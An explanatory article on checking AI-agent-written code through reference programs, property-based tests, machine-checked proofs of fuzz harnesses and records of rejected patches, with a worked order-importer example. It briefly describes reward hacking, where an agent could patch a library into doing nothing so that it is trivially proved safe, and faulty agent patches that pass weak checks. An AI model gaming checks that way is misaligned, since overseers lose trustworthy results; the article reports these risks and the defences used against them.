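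Comparing two programs that should behave alike is called differential testing. Carlini's version is indirect, because GCC only helps to locate the fault. The test result still depends on whether the kernel works, so a compiler mistake that doesn't stop the kernel from working would go unnoticed.

A more direct version gives both programs the same input and compares the results. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how Anthropic did this with an AI-written interpreter for part of the Python language. The interpreter and CPython, the standard Python interpreter, ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs and agreed on 99.95 percent of them. The roughly 850 disagreements were known edge cases.

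Few projects have a reference as good as GCC. Checking against a reference program is most useful when an agent translates a program into another language or makes it faster, because the old version already defines the right results. But it can't reveal a mistake that both programs share.

The finished compiler still needs GCC in places. Linux boots on x86 processors using 16-bit code that must fit in 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that step, which Carlini describes as cheating. The agents' assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still somewhat buggy. One agent had the job of making the compiled code efficient, but that code is still less efficient than what GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off.

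Carlini also had one agent merge duplicate code and another criticise the design. He rates the Rust code's quality as reasonable but nowhere near an expert's. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026).

### One rule for every malformed quantity

In property-based testing, a developer writes a rule that should hold for all inputs of some kind, and a tool generates inputs to find one that breaks it. The developer doesn't have to work out the right answer for each input. For example, the gzip file that an agent cut short in the TestJack audit would have failed a rule that decompressing a file must return the original data.

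For the shop's order importer, the rule is that no malformed quantity may become a valid order. With Hypothesis, a property-based testing tool for Python, it could look like this:

```python
@given(st.text(alphabet="0123456789O-_"))
def test_malformed_quantity_is_rejected(text):
    assume(text != "" and not text.isdigit())
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        read_quantity(text)
```

Hypothesis generates strings from digits, the capital letter O, the minus sign and the underscore. The `assume` line skips blanks and plain numbers, and every other string must raise an error. The agent's patch would fail almost at once. With enough tries, Hypothesis would also find a less expected case.

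| Quantity | Old code | Agent's patch | Narrower patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| `1O` | error | 0 | error |
| `-3` | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| `1_0` | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Python's `int` accepts underscores between digits and a leading minus sign, so all three versions would let a customer order minus three items. A comparison with the old code would expose only the mistake with `1O`, because all three versions handle minus signs and underscores the same way. The shop might use negative quantities for returns, so somebody who knows the business has to decide whether `-3` is malformed.

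The rule also has to be strong enough to catch faults. "The importer never raises an error" covers all inputs too, but the agent's faulty patch satisfies it. Mutation testing can help expose such a weak rule, because many planted faults would not violate it.

### Agents that look for rules in existing code

Developers use property-based testing less than ordinary tests, partly because good rules are hard to think of. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, including Carlini, had an agent, Claude Opus 4.1 in Claude Code, look for them. It read a module's code and documentation, proposed rules, wrote Hypothesis tests, and checked each failure before reporting a bug.

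The agent ran on 933 modules from 100 Python packages and wrote 984 bug reports. Two of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50. They judged 56 percent to be valid bugs, with a 95 percent interval from 42 to 70, and 32 percent to be both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. The two reviewers often disagreed before they discussed their verdicts, which shows how hard it is to judge whether something is a bug in an unfamiliar project.

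The agent cost $5.56 per report, or $9.93 per valid bug if 56 percent of all reports were valid. That percentage is probably a little high, because the sample left out the fifth of the reports that a model had scored lowest. If none of those were valid, the share would be about 45 percent and each valid bug would cost about $12.40. Neither figure includes the time people spend rejecting false alarms. A better scoring system helped separate valid reports from false alarms, and 18 of the 21 reports with the top score were valid.

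One real bug was in NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work. A function that draws random numbers from a distribution with no negative values sometimes returned a negative number because of rounding. In another package, a function that should split a dictionary into chunks returned the first chunk over and over. The maintainers of both packages merged fixes.

Many of the false alarms arose because the agent didn't know what the developers intended. For example, it tested the rule that Easter always falls on a Sunday and found years in which the `dateutil` library returned another day. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the dates belonged to the older Julian calendar, but agreed that it was confusing.

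To limit such mistakes, Maaz and colleagues told the agent to test only rules that the code is clearly meant to follow, based on its documentation or how other code uses it. The second kind of evidence could have prevented the problem with the order importer, because the billing module relies on the error.

### Turning random tests into proofs

Even a million generated inputs can miss the one that exposes a fault. A formal proof covers every possible input by reasoning about the code, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a language model makes things up, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again.

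The largest example so far began with fuzzing, which means running a program on masses of random data to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for many open-source libraries. It uses fuzz harnesses, small programs that pass the data to a library's functions. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had turned 239 of these test programs, from 123 libraries, into proofs. Anthropic published the work as *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how it was done:

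1. Software compiles the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor. Built-in checks make the program crash on any invalid use of memory.
2. The software combines this program with formal models of RISC-V and Linux, and generates the statement to prove. Nobody writes any part of it by hand.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, a language for formal proofs, and Rocq's checker verifies it.
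4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software generates a new statement for the patched program, and Claude proves that instead.

For a program *P*, the statement is roughly

for every input *x* smaller than 64 MB, *P*(*x*) exits normally.

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could cover them all. Some harnesses also check a rule, such as the one about compressing and decompressing a file, and the proof then covers that rule too.

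A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and the total is 180 million, the figure in the headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Hardly anyone needs to read the proofs, because the checker verifies them. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's project took a few weeks.

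Claude also found hundreds of bugs along the way. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to try.

An agent that can patch the library could hack the reward, since a program that does nothing is the easiest to prove safe. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and audited the changes.

### What the proofs leave out

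The proofs cover only programs that run on a single thread, have all their code in one file, and receive less than 64 MB of input, so they don't show that the 123 libraries are free of bugs. OpenNET notes that faults involving several threads, separately loaded libraries or misbehaving hardware remain possible. Anthropic is publishing the statements that Claude could not prove. Where Claude patched a library, the proof applies to the patched version, so users of the original get no protection until its maintainers adopt the fix.

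Most computers that run these libraries don't have RISC-V processors either. A proof for the more common x86 type would need a different and harder model. A security firm has since published what it believes is the first such proof for a complete x86 program of this kind. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents the proof as the start of a longer project.

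The biggest gap is that a fuzz harness normally calls a few functions in a fixed order. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small invented library that reads data in pieces. Its read function limits each request to the total length of the data instead of the length that remains. With 64 bytes of data, a first request for 40 bytes works, but a second request for 40 bytes starts at byte 40 and runs 16 bytes past the end. The harness opens the data, reads once and closes it, so the proof that the harness never crashes is correct but doesn't rule out this bug.

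Lim and colleagues then examined 29 of the 32 libraries with published proofs. On average, the fuzz harnesses called 22.1 percent of the functions that each library offers to other programs. The proofs may cover a larger share of the code, because one function can rely on many others. But the figure doesn't measure the order of the calls, which was the problem in the invented library.

To fix this, they had agents write broader harnesses, which treat the input as a list of operations and carry out any sequence that the library's documentation allows. These harnesses call 89.3 percent of the functions on average, and ordinary fuzzing with them found new bugs. Nobody has proved the harnesses safe yet, and this will be harder because a proof must cover sequences of any length and all the state the library keeps between calls.

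Experience with another proved program suggests that a proof is reliable for the code it covers. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* recounts how ten agents wrote a version of the compression library zlib and proved it correct in Lean, another proof language. Fuzzing then ran the program 105 million times and found no memory errors in the code generated from Lean. It did find two bugs, but jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that both were outside the part that the proofs covered.

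### Proving the wrong statement

A checker confirms that a proof establishes its statement, but not that the statement is the one the user needed. For example, an agent told to prove that the order importer never raises an error would succeed with the faulty patch and fail with the narrower, better one.

The danger is greater when a model writes the statement as well as the proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench, which included the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. A model translated the claim into Lean but restricted *x* to whole numbers. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false claim became provable.

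A model can also describe the wrong program. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. In the same benchmark, leading models' descriptions were almost always valid formal language but matched the real code only about 46 percent of the time. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in stressing the need for experts, but these results come from other researchers.

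Generating the statement mechanically, as Anthropic and Theorem did, avoids both errors, but the statement can't be better than the harness it came from.

### Recording the rule behind a rejected patch

A patch can break rules that nobody has written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of how software should work. These bugs rarely cause the crashes that automated tools detect.

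Castle and Rubeck (2026), in *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches*, propose that a project should keep a record whenever an expert rejects a plausible patch for breaking an unwritten rule. For the order importer, the record might contain:

- the case: a quantity of "1O"
- the rejected patch: return 0 for any text that is not a number
- the right result: an error, so that the order goes to the clerk
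- the rule: only a blank counts as 0
- the person who approved the rule: the head of billing

An agent could pass a test for "1O" by special-casing that string, because the test would contain both the input and the correct result. The rule also covers "2O", and the next agent or developer can learn from it why the error matters.

Castle and Rubeck keep the rules in a document they call a sketch. If the sketch covers a failure, the agent repairs the code. If a rule is missing or wrong, a person must approve the correct result and the narrowest general rule that the case supports. The agent then updates the sketch and the code. Its work must pass the saved cases, and a model or a person separately checks the output against the sketch.

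They tried this on an invented application with GPT-5.4 mini, and 8 of 14 prepared cases exposed a missing or mistaken rule. They then compared three versions of the program on 21 held-out cases.

| Version of the program | Recorded cases passed | Withheld cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| Built from the raw examples | 8 of 8 | 14 of 21 |
| Rebuilt from the final sketch | 8 of 8 | 17 of 21 |
| Repaired step by step | 8 of 8 | 16 of 21 |

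The written rules may have helped, but a lead of three cases could easily be due to chance, and Castle and Rubeck ran the experiment with only one model and one order of cases. Each of the three versions passed every recorded case but failed at least four of the others, so code can overfit to the records as it can to any other set of tests. The check against the sketch caught some faults that the saved cases missed, including a premature rule about empty input.

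### What each method needs and costs

| Method | Needs | Catches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference program | A trusted program that does the same job | Differences on the inputs tried | Little if the reference exists, plus time to explain each difference |
| General rule with generated inputs | A rule for all inputs and a way to generate them | Violations on the inputs tried | About $10 per valid bug for Maaz and colleagues, plus human review |
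| Machine-checked proof | An exact statement and a formal model of the machine | Every violation within the stated limits | Weeks of agents' work for 123 libraries, and new proofs when the code changes |
| Record of rejected patches | An expert who notices the fault | Repeats of a known mistake | The expert's time for each case |

For an ordinary patch like the one to the order importer, the general rule seems the best choice. It takes a few lines to write and would have caught the fault before any customer got a wrong bill, whereas a record would normally come after the first complaint. A proof is easier to justify for a library that reads files from strangers, because an attacker can search for an input that nobody tested.

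None of the four measures maintainability. The 240-line `main()` function from SlopCodeBench could match a reference program, satisfy every rule and have a proof that it never crashes. A record of rejected patches comes closest, since it preserves the reasons behind the code for the next developer. References and general rules can also make it safer to tidy up bad code, because a developer can rewrite a function and check that it still behaves the same way. Proofs about compiled programs are less convenient for this, because even a rewrite that changes no behaviour can produce different machine instructions, which the old proof does not cover.
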